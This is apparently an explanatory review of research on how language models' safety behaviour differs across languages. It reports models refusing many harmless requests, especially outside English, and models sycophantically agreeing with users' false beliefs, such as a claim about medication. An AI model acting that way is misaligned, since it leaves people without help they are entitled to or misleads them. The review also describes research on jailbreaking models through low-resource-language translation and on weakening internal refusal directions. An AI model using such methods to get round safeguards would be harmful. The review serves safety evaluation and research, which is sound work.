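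The models gave safe answers more often in Hindi and Marathi, and refused or answered ambiguously more often in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless requests in Punjabi, so a Punjabi speaker using it would mostly have got no help with ordinary questions.

### Two smaller tests

In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to half the requests in Zulu. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, May 2026) found that single requests translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa or Zulu were ineffective against ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, but this did not hold for longer conversations.

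In September, Gaikwad reported a small test of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. It gave 35 to the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 9.3% of the 375 answers in those languages. Zero unsafe answers in 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% in English.

Gaikwad compares his 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and considers the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. His figure is an average over languages, while the 79% counts every request on which the model failed in at least one language. The average in the 2023 test was 35%. If Gaikwad had also counted requests that way, his rate across five languages would have been between 11% and 47%, depending on how often the model failed on the same requests in different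 languages. He also tested a different model with different requests.

### Requests that a model answered safely in English

The widest recent test, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026), tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It counts only requests that a model answered safely in English, and measures how many of them the same model answers unsafely in another language.

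Take a model that receives 200 harmful requests, with invented numbers. It answers 180 of them safely in English. When it receives those 180 in language L, it answers 54 unsafely. The conditional rate is

54 ÷ 180 = 30%.

This measure excludes the other 20 requests because the model had already answered them unsafely in English, so an unsafe answer in language L would be little evidence of the effect of translation. In Migone's results, models gave unsafe answers in another language to an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests they had answered safely in English.

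The rate can be above zero, however, even when a model is equally safe in English and language L. If a model answers a random 10% of harmful requests unsafely in every language, 10% of the requests it answered safely in English will still get unsafe answers in language L. The rate also leaves out requests that a model answers unsafely in English and safely in language L, so it can't show that a model is less safe in English. To judge how much of a 21.9% rate is due to language, readers need to know how often the same model was unsafe in English.

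Conditioning on English also makes it hard to rank the models. Migone calculated the rates from the same answers in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. An example with two hypothetical models shows how this can happen. The first calculation divides each model's count by the number of requests that model answered safely in English. The second divides both models' counts by 110, the number of requests that both answered safely in English.

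| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 180 | 120 |
| Of these, unsafe in language L | 54 | 33 |
| **Rate on the model's own set** | **30%** | **27.5%** |
| Safe in English for both models | 110 | 110 |
| Of these, unsafe in language L | 22 | 30 |
| **Rate on the shared set** | **20%** | **27.3%** |

Model A looks worse in the first calculation and better in the second because it passed 70 requests in English that B failed. These requests are probably harder, and they account for 32 of A's 54 unsafe answers in language L. The first calculation counts those 32 answers against A because A passed the same requests in English, but it leaves out B's failures on them. Neither calculation is wrong, but a buyer looking for the safer model would choose differently depending on which one a report used.

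Migone also found that unsafe answers were most common in broadly the same language families for all the models. He warns that this pattern is confounded with degenerate translations, such as those that break down into repetition or nonsense. If machine translation breaks down most often in those families, bad translation and weak safety training could produce the same ranking of languages. The ranking also differed between models, and these differences were statistically significant and survived all of Migone's controls. They are better evidence that the models themselves matter, since a broken translation would presumably affect every model that received it.

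Welo Data (2026) named Migone its vice-president of research and innovation in January. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer Across Languages* describes the company as a division of Welocalize that supplies multilingual training data for AI, so it gains if developers decide that they need more safety data in more languages. Welo Data (2025) announced a study of cross-language safety in November, with another employee, David Harper, as lead author. That study also covered ten models and 79 languages, so it was probably an earlier version of the same work. Migone's commercial connection is a reason to want an independent repetition, although he himself reports the unstable ranking and the translation problem, neither of which helps the company's case.

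### Agreeing with the user

A model can also fail on a request it has no reason to refuse. Suppose the woman in Dodoma writes that she is sure her grandson can take both tablets, and the chatbot agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's opinion whether or not it is true.

Shah and Singh (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages and on 33 topics in June 2026, using 1.1 million test instances. Sycophancy rose sharply in low-resource languages, which they link partly to the way models split words into pieces. It rose about as much on safety-critical topics, where a false belief could hurt somebody, as on harmless ones.

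A model may agree more in Swahili because it is more deferential in that language, or because its Swahili is too weak to detect the mistake. The result is the same for the woman with the tablets, but the two causes need different remedies. Her message is not a harmful request, so a benchmark of harmful requests would not detect the fault, and training the model to refuse more of them in Swahili would not help her.

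*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) looks for requests where the language alone changes the model's response. It counts cases in which a model agrees with the user in exactly one language and disagrees or stays neutral in all the others. This measure treats English like any other language, so it can detect a fault that occurs only in English, which Migone's can't. But the study covers only Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, so it can't test Shah and Singh's finding about low-resource languages.

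### Where the studies agree and differ

Nearly all of these studies found that at least some models behave less safely in some languages than in others. Most also found the worst results in languages with little data, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe the work they reviewed as consistent on this point. The pattern has appeared with different sets of requests, with human and machine translation, and with human and automated judges, so a fault in one test is unlikely to explain it.

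The size of the gap now varies between studies, depending largely on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that in tests from October 2026, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered none of the harmful requests in Albanian, Amharic or Belarusian. The open model Olmo-32B had a harmful-response rate of 1.1% in Chinese, 24.4% in Albanian and 26.8% in Belarusian. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and found almost no gap for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its harmful-response rate was 7 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English and 1 point lower in Pidgin. The researchers take this as a sign that its safety training carries over better than that of the other five models, though it could still do badly in a language that was not tested.

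Models can also fail in opposite ways outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two small open models in English and eleven other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe requests at about the same rate in every language, but it also refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A test that counted only harmful answers would show a language gap in Llama but would miss the one in Qwen, which refused more harmless requests outside English.

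A model can have a low harmful-response rate in a low-resource language because it understands the language poorly. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Aya 101's harmful-response rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The researchers attribute the low rate to the model's poor comprehension of Yoruba, which scored only 0.28. A later version with better comprehension but no further safety training could well have a higher harmful-response rate.

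## Recent models that are less safe in English than in other languages

Some newer models are least safe in English even though, unlike Aya 101, they seem to understand the other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo, May 2026, revised August 2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in any of nine other languages. This is the strongest evidence so far against the simple claim that models are less safe in languages with less data.

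### 1.9 million answers

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, the 2023 dataset, which has 315 harmful requests in English and translations of them into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. They sent each request ten times, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In total they collected

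61 configurations × 315 requests × 10 languages × 10 runs ≈ 1.9 million answers.

A configuration is a model plus settings that control how random its answers are. The 61 configurations use only 16 models: six from Google, four from xAI (all versions of Grok), three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from DeepSeek. Most are smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

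The settings made little difference. Two configurations of the same model differed about a tenth as much in estimated safety as configurations of different models with similar harmful-response rates. So the 61 results are closer to 16 independent pieces of evidence than to 61.

GPT-5.2 graded the answers on a scale that runs from a clear refusal to step-by-step help. Two people each checked 300 of its grades. One agreed with 93% of its judgments about whether an answer was safe, and the other agreed with 97%.

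### Separating the causes

A model's rate of harmful responses can reflect several causes. If a model gives more harmful answers in Swahili than in English, its safety training may be weak in Swahili, Swahili may be harder for all models, or translation may have changed a few of the requests. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues apply the same theory to eight safety benchmarks, partly because the benchmarks overlap so much that their combined scores are hard to interpret.

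Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols mean:

| Symbol | What it measures | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How robust the model is | Model |
| δ | How much more or less robust the model is in this language | Model and language |
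| β | How hard the request is to handle safely | Request |
| γ | How much harder this language is for all models | Language |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language, beyond what β and γ explain | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones | Request |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so θ is the model's robustness in English.

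Take an invented case with α = 1, θ = 2, δ = 0 and β = 0. The model's chance of answering safely is:

- in English, σ(2) ≈ 0.88;
- in a slightly harder language, with γ = 0.2, σ(1.8) ≈ 0.86;
- in that language, for a request with τ = 1.5, σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57.

The language hardly matters overall here, but the share of harmful answers to one request rises from 14% to 43%. If five of the 315 requests had such a gap, the average for the language would change by less than half a percentage point, and a developer who looked only at the average would probably miss them.

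The formula also allows for models that are safer outside English. If the same model had δ = 0.5 in this language, its chance of answering an ordinary request safely would be σ(2.3) ≈ 0.91, higher than in English.

Adding 0.1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.1 from τ for every Swahili request leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so γ and τ can't be determined from the answers alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for these. In tests on simulated data, this procedure worked well when translation made some requests harder and others easier, but it did worse than a random choice when translation made half of the requests harder and none easier. This is a reason for some caution about the estimates of τ, but it doesn't affect the count of 22, because the plain harmful-response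 rates give the same count.

### Which models did worst in English

The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones, so the other two came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the older studies. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model only once, English was the least safe language for six of the 16. Five of those six must be the four Grok models and the DeepSeek model. "More than a third of models" therefore describes the sample fairly, but the proportion depends heavily on how many versions of Grok the sample included.

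Zhang and colleagues give detailed rates for Grok:

| Language | Harmful answers | After removing blocked answers and failures to understand |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Most of the difference came from the versions that answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Their rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions had much lower rates, but the rate was still higher in English (10.0%) than in Bengali (6.8%).

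Grok also distorts the average across all the models. English had the highest overall harmful-response rate of the ten languages, but 39 of the 61 configurations had their highest rate in another language. Grok's answers alone add 5.8 percentage points to the overall rate in English, compared with 3.2 points in Bengali.

### Low rates from poor understanding

To test how much poor understanding explained Grok's lower rates, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the language. It found 2,040 among 50,400 answers in Javanese, or 4%, and only 330 in Bengali. Even if all 2,040 had been harmful instead, the Javanese rate would have been about 19%, still below the English rate. Grok was also less safe in English than in Italian and Chinese, which it is unlikely to have failed to understand.

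The check probably caught only obvious failures, such as replies unrelated to the request. A model may also roughly understand a request but give an answer too vague to help a criminal. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found signs of this in the two small open models it tested. When the researchers used long requests written to get around safeguards, the answers that weren't refusals were less harmful outside English. On a scale up to 100, their average harmfulness was 73 in English for both models, compared with 51 in the other languages for Llama-3.1-8B and 55 for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers think the models followed these complicated requests less competently in other languages.

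The 768-token limit on answers added to the effect. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and languages in other scripts need more of them for the same content. More answers outside English were therefore cut off, and an unfinished answer usually gives less help. MultiJail's requests are mostly short and direct, so competence should matter less there, but nobody has shown that Grok's answers in Javanese were as detailed as its answers in English.

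*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separately measured whether models accept a harmful request that involves fetching a web page and how harmful the result is if they do. Once models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had accepted a request, they did less harm in Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole than in English. But they accepted so many more requests in these languages that the total harm was still higher than in English.

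### Requests that cause trouble in one language

The low-resource languages did have the most requests with large request-specific gaps. Excluding the anchors, τ was greater than the size of the general language effect γ for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models' answers to the same request also varied more between runs in low-resource languages, so a test that sends each request once is more likely to get an unrepresentative answer in those languages.

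The size of τ depends mostly on the particular request. Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of its variation. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps tend to occur in physical crimes, with theft first, but that ranking relies heavily on one request about stealing a car. Among the 100 largest gaps, 18 concern theft and average 4.02. The car request accounts for at least seven of the 18, with gaps between 5.0 and 8.6. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the ranking. The request was also mistranslated into Bengali, so that version was no longer about theft.

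Bad translation explains surprisingly little of the overall variation, though. The correlation between translation quality and τ was about −0.10, and squaring it gives the share of the variation that the two have in common:

(−0.10)² = 0.01, or 1%.

Native speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai rated 945 translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible. Those 40 had an average τ of 0.58, while the good translations averaged 0.13. So a bad translation can make a large difference to a single request, but bad translations were too rare to account for most of the gaps.

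The native speakers examined 30 of the requests that were translated perfectly but still had a large gap, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. In five of the 12, the meaning was the same but the request sounded different in the other language, for instance less threatening or less specific.

The evidence doesn't show that culture causes 40% of these failures. The native speakers didn't check requests that had no gap for cultural mismatches, and because MultiJail contains many American references, they might have found mismatches in a fair number of those too. Each language also had only one native speaker. Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch as only a plausible explanation, and 18 of the 30 cases have no known explanation.

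### Doubts about the reversal

The most serious reason to doubt these results is that English speakers wrote the requests in MultiJail. A request may be more pointed in its original language and so draw more harmful answers there, which would make English look less safe than it is.

Two findings count against this explanation. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, even though all the models received the same requests. The reversal also appeared with XSafety, where most of the English requests are themselves translations from Chinese. Pointed wording may still affect a permissive model like Grok more than a cautious one. Ruling that out would require equivalent sets of requests written by native speakers of each language, and no such dataset exists.

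MultiJail also has no harmless requests for measuring over-refusal, so Grok's lower rate in Bengali could just mean that it refuses more requests of every kind in that language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests harmless or mostly harmless, based on their wording alone. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing that request counts as a safe answer, even though it helps nobody.

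The choice of judge probably matters less here. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet regraded the answers of one Grok configuration, its rate changed by about one and four percentage points, respectively. The gap between English and Bengali for Grok models without reasoning was almost 17 points.

Nobody has yet explained the reversal. If developers protect their home language best, that would explain only some of the results. It would fit *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), which had already found DeepSeek's models more likely to produce harmful content in English than in Chinese. It wouldn't explain why DeepSeek's model was also less safe in English than in Bengali and Swahili, or why Grok, which comes from an American company, was less safe in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may aim for different balances between helpfulness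 and safety. That could explain why the models differ by company, but not why a permissive company's model would be more permissive in English.

### Open models and other tests

Zhang and colleagues left out open models because of cost. *How I Aligned Your Model* covers some of them. It starts from 200 English requests from HarmBench, which are short and direct, and 500 from WildGuardMix, which are often more elaborate. The table gives the rate of harmful responses to the English requests and the average rate for the translated versions.

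| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, 59 other languages | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, 43 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |

Llama was less safe in English on both HarmBench and WildGuardMix, so the reversal also occurs in an open model. Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus were safer in English on both sets. Gemma was less safe in English on HarmBench but safer in English on WildGuardMix, so the direction of the gap can depend on the choice of test requests.

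The 13.0% for Llama overstates its problem with English. To make the translated versions, the researchers first turned the original requests into templates and filled these with new details. When they put the English requests through the same process, Llama's rate in English dropped to 8.0%, so most of its apparent gap on HarmBench came from the rewriting. By that measure, Llama was less safe in 15 of the 59 other languages than in English.

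*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) provides a partial check on the findings for Grok and DeepSeek. It tested 14 models with requests in English, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Its safety score gives one point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive answer and none for full compliance. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.49 in English and 0.52 over all four languages, and DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.45 and 0.48, so DeepSeek was again slightly less safe in English. Grok 4.3, a later version than those in Zhang and colleagues' study, averaged 0.72 both in English and over all four languages. Most other models scored a little lower over all four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53.

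None of those languages is low-resource, so *AIR-BENCH Live* can't show whether Grok 4.3 is still safer in Bengali or Swahili than in English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores in every language because their providers' filters blocked all the requests before they reached the models, so those scores don't measure how safe the models themselves are.

The evidence on AI agents is mixed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested three models in seven languages over conversations of several messages, and found that agents weren't consistently easier to misuse in languages other than English. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu than in English, while Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu.

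In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, by contrast, every model accepted more harmful requests outside English. On average, the models accepted 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. The four closed models accepted 39.1% in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They accepted about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so they were not simply more willing to accept any request in Igbo. The two studies used different tasks and measures, which may explain why their results differ.

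### How far English results carry over

The reversal shows that models are not always safer in languages with more data. This is true even among languages other than English. On the translated HarmBench requests, Llama-3.3-70B had a harmful-response rate of 14.5% in Japanese and 1.4% in Tagalog, which has far less data. Low-resource languages may still be riskier for many models, as the GPT results and the tool-use test suggest, but testers can't assume this about a new model.

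There is still a case for testing in more languages, because a model's rate in English doesn't show what its rate in another language will be. An English test would understate the danger of Olmo in Albanian and overstate the danger of Grok in Bengali, and a developer can't know in advance which mistake it would be making.

Results from other languages can still help predict whether a model's answers in a given language will be safe. Zhang and colleagues removed all the answers in one language and used the other nine languages to predict which of the removed answers were safe. The predictions scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Robust models tend to be robust in every language, and a request that is hard to handle safely in nine languages is usually hard in the tenth.

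But the formula scored 0.875 both with and without τ. This makes sense because nobody can estimate how much harder a particular request is in Javanese without any answers in Javanese. When the researchers instead removed a random fifth of all the answers, which left some from every language, adding τ raised the score from 0.89 to 0.94. A Grok model could therefore be safer in Javanese than in English on average and still give harmful answers to particular requests only in Javanese. Its developer would have to test it in Javanese to find those requests.

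## Why safety training in English carries over only in part

The predictions by Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of what makes a model refuse is shared across its languages, yet some failures occur in only one language. To explain both, we need to look at how cross-lingual transfer works inside a model.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of layers before it picks each word of its answer. Researchers can record these numbers, which make up the model's internal state. Safety training in English adjusts the calculations so that a request for help with forging a cheque, for example, leads to a refusal. For that refusal to fire in Hausa without any safety training in Hausa, three things have to happen:

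1. **Understanding:** the Hausa request leads to an internal state that captures what the user wants.
2. **Recognising harm:** that state differs from the state for a harmless request, such as how to cash a cheque.
3. **Refusing:** the difference is large enough, and of the right kind, to trigger the refusal that the model learned in English.

A failure at any of these points can produce the same harmful answer, so the rate of harmful responses doesn't show where the failure occurred.

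Some evidence suggests that models represent other languages in a form close to English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) decoded the internal states of four open models as they wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its intermediate layers before it wrote the French ones. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on far more languages. If models also processed Hausa words this way, a harmful request in Hausa could trigger a refusal learned in English. However, the study tested no African language, and a model that has read very little Hausa may not link Hausa words to their English equivalents.

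### Safety training in the low-resource languages themselves

Instead of relying on transfer, a developer could do the safety training in Hausa. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried this with Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. They machine-translated English safety examples and trained the model on ten languages at once, five high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They also tested Meta's chat version of the model. The table gives the average harmful-response rates.

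| Version of the model | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap appeared because the training worked much better in the high-resource languages, although Shen and colleagues had balanced the amount of data between languages. Training on a single low-resource language helped neither group of languages.

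The reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, is part of the reason. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. Reinforcement learning in a low-resource language such as Igbo therefore rewarded answers more or less at random. But this can't explain the weak effect of supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use a reward model.

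Shen and colleagues attribute both failures to pre-training, in which the model saw too little text in these languages to understand them. To test this, they fine-tuned ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pre-training on multilingual text. Its rates were 55.0% in high-resource languages and 68.2% in low-resource ones. Both were 2.4 points better than ordinary Llama 2's, so the extra pre-training helped slightly but left the gap unchanged at 13.2 points.

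Poor translation could also explain part of the result, since a model can't learn much from garbled Kamba text. The rates also leave out irrelevant answers, and before safety training only 33.0% of the model's answers in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones were relevant to the request. The experiment shows that translated safety data did little for a weak model in languages it barely understood, but such data might still help a model that understands Hausa well.

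### One refusal mechanism for many languages

Later researchers looked for the cause inside the models. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single "direction" in a model's internal state. Researchers find this direction by averaging the states for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for many harmless ones. A model is more likely to refuse a request whose state lies further along this direction. Researchers with access to a model's internals can strengthen or weaken the direction and see whether the model refuses more or less.

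*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the XSafety team) tested whether the refusal direction is the same in 14 languages. When the researchers weakened the direction found in English, models answered many more harmful requests in all the other languages. Weakening the directions found in German, Chinese or Thai had nearly as strong an effect. So these models don't seem to have a separate refusal mechanism for each language, which should help safety training in English carry over to other languages.

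Wang and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rates outside English to models' weaker recognition of harm. In other languages, the internal states for harmful and harmless requests lie closer together, so the refusal signal is weaker. The team measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are more distinct. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

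The score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, though, and Llama still answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 3.5% in German. So poor separation, at least by this measure, doesn't explain why the model answered so many of them in Yoruba.

Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, was where the shared mechanism worked least well. Strengthening the English direction cut Gemma-2-9B's harmful-response rate to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

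Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, with one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Strengthening the English direction helped in all three:

| Language | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English direction therefore does have an effect in Bashkir and Tajik, but many harmful answers remain. (Belarusian is in class 3 of the Joshi scheme, so it is not low-resource by the usual cut-off.)

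Ivanova also tried directions found in Bashkir and Tajik, and concludes that these don't reliably change refusals in any language. To compare languages fairly, the paper divides each increase in harmful answers by the largest increase possible, since a rate of 92% can't rise by much. By that measure, the Tajik direction had a considerable effect in Belarusian, where weakening it raised the rate from 24.7% to 71.9%:

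(71.9 − 24.7) ÷ (100 − 24.7) ≈ 0.63, or 63% of the possible increase.

The Bashkir direction had much less effect, which makes sense because the model refused only about 12% of harmful requests in Bashkir, leaving few refusals from which to derive a direction. Universality seems to be a matter of degree, as Ivanova also writes. The translations are a weak point because Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not of the three languages themselves.

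### Recognising harm without refusing

A refusal mechanism shared across languages helps little if harmful requests in languages such as Swahili don't trigger it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models often detect the harm in such requests but still don't refuse. They tested three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

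Aziz and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far the model's state lay along that direction. They calculated the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing). The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above 0.5 even in the worst cases, including languages in which the models seldom refused.

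A model can have a perfect AUC and never refuse. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it refuses any request with a score above 6.

| | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 10 | All |
| Language L | 0 | 1 | None |

If no score is more than 0.4 from its group's average, every harmful request in language L still scores higher than every harmless one, but the harmful requests score too low to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Strengthening the signal restored many of the missing refusals, and the low-resource languages needed more strengthening than the others.

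The title claims more than the results support, because lower scores are themselves a weakness in how the model represents harm. The paper's more careful conclusion is that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The test may also have been too easy. Its harmful requests come from safety benchmarks, while the harmless ones in the original dataset come from a general collection of instructions. A score might therefore separate the two partly by subject rather than by harm.

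### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a gloomier conclusion in August 2026. They tested four open models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and had native speakers correct the translated requests. For each language, they found the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much of the English difference it reproduced:

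retained signal = (difference in language L, measured along the English direction ÷ size of the English difference) × 100%

In the invented case above, language L retains 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The real figures for three of the models, with literal translations, were mostly lower:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
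| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |

A negative figure means that harmful requests were slightly further from an English-style refusal than harmless ones were. Only Swahili in Llama kept a substantial part of the signal. Native speakers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

Oppong and colleagues mainly blame a weak link between understanding a harmful request and refusing it. Their best example is a harmful request that Mistral complied with in fluent, grammatical Swahili. But their native speakers also found many answers that suggest the models didn't understand the request. Qwen2.5 drifted into French, Wolof or Yoruba when the request was in Twi, and produced corrupted script in Amharic. So whether the same model fails at understanding or at refusing probably depends on the language.

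The researchers acknowledge that their measurements are correlational. They didn't change the internal signal to see whether refusals changed with it. Models also split Amharic words into many tokens, which may distort the measured states whether or not a prompt is harmful.

### Whether these findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues showed that changing one signal affects refusals in many languages, which can be true even if a Hausa request produces little of that signal by itself. The invented example shows that the AUC can be near 1, as in Aziz and colleagues' work, when only 10% of the signal is retained. The AUC depends only on whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, while the retained signal depends on how much higher they score.

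The negative figures are harder to reconcile. Both teams tested Llama and Qwen2.5 in Swahili and Amharic. In three of the four combinations of model and language, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, while Aziz and colleagues found that they clearly tended to score higher.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. The two teams also used different requests and read Llama's internal state at different depths. Ivanova found signs that the refusal signal for Bashkir and Tajik lies at different depths from the English one, so a measurement at one depth could miss it. Depth is less likely to explain the results for Qwen2.5, which both teams read at almost the same depth. Running both measures on the same requests would show which difference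 matters.

### Producing safety data in many languages

Some preference training in English seems to improve safety in other languages too. Oppong and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of this, by Dang and colleagues in 2024 and Hong and colleagues in 2025. But they object that this evidence relies on literal translations and on languages with a moderate or large amount of data, so it is weak evidence about Twi.

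Developers can also produce safety data for each language, which is now much cheaper than it was for Shen and colleagues. *How I Aligned Your Model* turns 2,500 harmful English requests into well over a million training and test requests in 44 languages. Filling its templates with harmless details produces requests that keep much of the original wording, so a model that refuses based on wording alone will wrongly refuse them. The researchers report that training on this data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal.

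In the human check, safety experts who were native or fluent speakers made 600 judgments in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened request still seemed harmful to them. Training a model to answer such requests could make it too permissive. The disputed labels may also overstate over-refusal, because some of those refusals may be right.

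Even with that allowance, models differ a lot in how many harmless requests they refuse. The table compares four models on the translated HarmBench requests and their harmless counterparts.

| Model | Harmful-response rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The newer Apertus model is much safer than the older one but refuses more than twice as many harmless requests. Qwen shows that a model can have a low harmful-response rate without refusing so many harmless requests, though it did refuse 17.0% of those based on WildGuardMix.

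### The cost to users

Safety training can make answers worse without causing a refusal. If the woman in Dodoma asks about paracetamol, a model might reply politely but leave out the dose. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, set out to measure both this loss and refusals. They gave harmless requests that sound risky to four large open models and to copies whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. GPT-5-mini then judged whether the original model or its copy gave the more helpful answer.

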